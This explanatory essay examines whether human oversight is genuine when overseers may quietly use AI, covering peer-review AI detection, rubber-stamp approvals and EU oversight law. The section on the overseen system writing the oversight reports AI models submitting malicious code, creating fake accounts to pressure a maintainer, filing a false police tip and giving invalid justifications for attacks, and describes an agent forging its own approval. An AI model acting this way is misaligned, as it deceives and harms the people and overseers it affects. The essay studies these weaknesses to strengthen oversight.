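The site's developers already used bot detection and limits on how fast anyone could vote, and they worked with Huang and colleagues to add logins and more bot checks. These measures make fake votes harder to cast, and personhood credentials would also limit how many accounts one operator could run. None of these defences shows that a voter read the answers, but a leaderboard can still be reliable with some careless voters if their choices don't systematically favour one model.

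### Peer review as a test of expert oversight

Journals and conferences ask experts to judge whether a paper is sound, much as a developer might ask experts to assess a model. Peer review is the best-measured case of this kind of oversight, because organisers have old reviews for comparison and thousands of new ones to screen.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) ran an AI-text detector on reviewers' reports for ten of its journals. The detector flagged 4.8% of the 7,211 reports from 2024, according to Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. Nearly all those flags were probably correct, since it flagged only four of 12,908 reports from before ChatGPT. But it couldn't distinguish reviews that an AI wrote from reviews that an AI translated or edited.

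AACR banned AI in peer review in late 2023. The number of reports flagged for AI text then fell from 46 to 34 in one quarter, a drop of 26%, though the researchers describe it as more than 50%. The number soon began rising again. AACR's requirement that authors disclose AI use did little better. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes *Nature*'s report that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, also citing *Nature*, AACR now screens reviews with Pangram, and one reviewer admitted using AI when asked about a flagged report.

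Rates were much higher at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram's detector classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half of all reviews. The company has an interest in finding AI text, but as a check it ran the detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews and classified none as fully AI-generated.

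Reviews with more AI involvement also gave higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers had delegated their judgement, because polishing a review's English shouldn't change its score. That is plausible but not certain, since hurried reviewers may be both more lenient and more likely to use AI. Each reviewer had an average of five papers to review in two weeks, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. A senior organiser called this load "much higher than what has been done in the past".

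ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It said it would use detectors only to choose reviews for a person to check, and would act only on concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. This protects honest reviewers from a detector's mistakes, but it would not catch an accurate AI review submitted by someone who had never opened the paper.

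ICML's hidden instructions provided stronger proof but caught fewer people. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They flagged about 1% of all reviews, from 506 reviewers, whereas 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted using a language model. The two figures have different denominators, but that is far from enough to explain the gap. Agarwal and colleagues say that the trick was public knowledge for almost all of the review period and that some models ignored the hidden instructions.

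Some of the accused reviewers wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility. The organisers made no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who judged a paper carefully and then had a chatbot write the review broke the rule as clearly as one who never read the paper. The penalty was rejection of the reviewer's own paper, which presumably also hurt co-authors who had broken no rule.

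### When the accused dispute the evidence

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, screened submitted papers instead of reviews in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track required people to write the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 of the track's 969 submissions without review. For another 123, it would require authors to provide a version history and show that AI hadn't added any substantive content.

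With Pangram's default settings, 42.7% of the track's submissions scored at least 90% AI. The chairs switched to shorter segments of about 100 words, which reduced that share to 12.7%. They also tested 12 uses of AI on passages from ten older papers, and Pangram flagged none of the clearly permitted uses, but ten papers are too few to rule out mistakes among hundreds of submissions.

One rejected researcher called the detector uncalibrated and ran it on papers by the track's own chairs. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, they scored between 24% and 69%, which the researcher said did not necessarily mean that an AI had written them. Those scores were below the 80% to 90% the track required for most rejections. But the track also rejected 22 papers that scored at least 50% because their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. The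 researcher's objection is stronger for these papers, and their rejections normally allowed no appeal.

There is also a question of what a correct flag shows. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, separates authors who let AI do much of the thinking (type B) from those who have their own ideas and let AI write them up (type C). A good detector flags both and almost nobody else, so

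P(type B | flagged) ≈ share of type B / (share of type B + share of type C)

If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, two-thirds of flagged papers are type B. If wrongly rejecting a paper is twice as bad as wrongly letting one through, rejecting every flagged paper is exactly as bad as accepting them all. If type C rises to 25% while type B stays at 40%, type B's share of flagged papers falls to 62%, and the organisers shouldn't reject a paper on the flag alone. These shares are invented, as Jessica says, and nobody knows the real ones.

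Jessica sets aside a further type, authors who write up an AI's ideas in their own words, as too rare to matter. They may be common among overseers. Someone who has to approve or reject a model can pass on an AI's verdict as her own in a few words, and no detector would flag those words.

### Open help and unread approvals

Many researchers want AI to help with peer review, and human reviewers often miss flaws without it. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that researchers inserted into a paper, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. They also cite a randomised study at ICLR 2025, in which 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, and the revised reviews were more informative. In their own survey, respondents broadly supported using AI for tasks such as polishing, but were more cautious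 about using it to assess a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

Conferences can provide such help openly. For its 2027 edition, ICLR gave authors access to a Google tool that criticises drafts before submission. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, say that only the authors see the feedback and that it is not used in review. When ICML offered the tool, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. That figure comes from authors who chose to respond, but it suggests that the tool does more than correct spelling.

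Rules are also shifting from bans towards disclosure. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in its 2026 papers. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) replaces that ban with a rule that allows AI-generated text if authors disclose it and remain fully responsible. PREreview, a website where researchers publish reviews of new papers, aims to make AI use visible without punishing reviewers for it, but still expects people to write the reviews, according to *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026). Disclosure alone hasn't settled the matter there, because some reviewers declare their AI use properly and publish many reviews very quickly.

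Emi relays the economist Alex Imas's argument that hidden AI reviews matter even if they are good. If AI can replace human judgement, a conference could generate the reviews itself. If it can't, a reviewer who submits an AI's opinion has withheld what the conference asked for. The organisers can't easily tell which case applies, because checking whether a review is right takes about as much work as reviewing the paper.

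The same distinction applies when people oversee AI systems. An engineer might have one AI summarise a 500-line code change written by another. If she reads the summary, examines the risky parts and then approves the change, she has made a judgement with help. If she approves the change because the summary recommends it, the record looks the same but nobody has checked the change.

Suppose an AI agent overlooks 10% of the harmful mistakes in its plans, and a careful human reader misses 20% of them. If their errors are unrelated, only 2% of harmful mistakes get past both. If she instead pastes each plan into another copy of the same AI and follows its advice, the copy will probably overlook most of the same mistakes, and up to 10% will get through, even though the company's records would still show two checks.

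A company can test whether approvals involve any checking by planting harmful requests among the real ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of them when she reads carefully would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000, so five misses in a row are strong evidence that she isn't reading carefully. If she catches them all, she may still be relying on a chatbot, but the company has at least learned that the check can stop requests of that kind.

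### When the overseen system writes the oversight

An AI acting under a person's name is the hardest submitter to deal with. In two incidents from July 2026, models used channels meant for people. In a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Anthropic disclosed in October.

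The attack on the software project caused no real-world harm, and the institute had switched off some safety filters for the test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. But the fake accounts exploited a general weakness. A maintainer will reasonably treat urgent requests from several users as stronger evidence than a request from one, and here the system that wrote the code was posing as all of the users.

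When a hurried annotator uses a chatbot to rate answers, the chatbot usually has no connection with those answers. But an AI that writes its own approval is deciding what happens to its own work, so any flaw in its goals or reasoning affects both the action and the check. It may also need only one false approval, at a moment it chooses, so statistical tests that build up evidence over hundreds of ratings are little use against it. If the agent works on the overseer's computer, it may be able to imitate her messages and write from her accounts. An approval can also be a single click, which has no writing style to examine.

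The AI's explanation of its conduct may not help either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. If an engineer has such a model draft the incident report and signs it unread, investigators will receive the model's justification as if it were the engineer's finding.

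Audits have the same problem if the auditor secretly relies on the model under audit. The model may fail to report a fault for the same reason that it has the fault. If the auditor discloses which findings came from which AI, readers can look for this problem. The auditor can also have a different model or a person repeat the most important checks.

False public tips use up investigators' time. Suppose a regulator receives 100 genuine tips a month about AI companies and can investigate 200 tips. If AI agents add 900 plausible false ones and the staff can't tell them apart, the staff will investigate only about 20 of the genuine tips. Requiring tipsters to identify themselves would reduce the number of false tips, but would also deter employees who fear losing their jobs. Personhood credentials could help because they let a tipster prove she is human without revealing who she is, although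 she could still lend her credential to an agent.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties for most high-risk systems until December 2027, and they don't generally cover an AI company's decision to release a chatbot.

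These articles are mainly about an overseer's ability to judge, and don't require evidence that she judged any particular case. The Act comes closest to requiring this for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Normally, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, and Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify them. The logs would still identify both people if they had clicked "confirm" without looking at the photographs.

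Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. European regulators say in their guidelines that a company can't avoid this restriction with a "token gesture" of human involvement, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They also advise companies to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

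A regulator could therefore look at what overseers did as well as who they were. If an employee approved 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she had an average of 72 seconds for each. If she rejected none, even those with obvious errors, that would be good evidence that the oversight was a formality. The regulator would find it much harder to show that an employee who spent ten minutes on each case and rejected a few had asked a chatbot which ones to reject.
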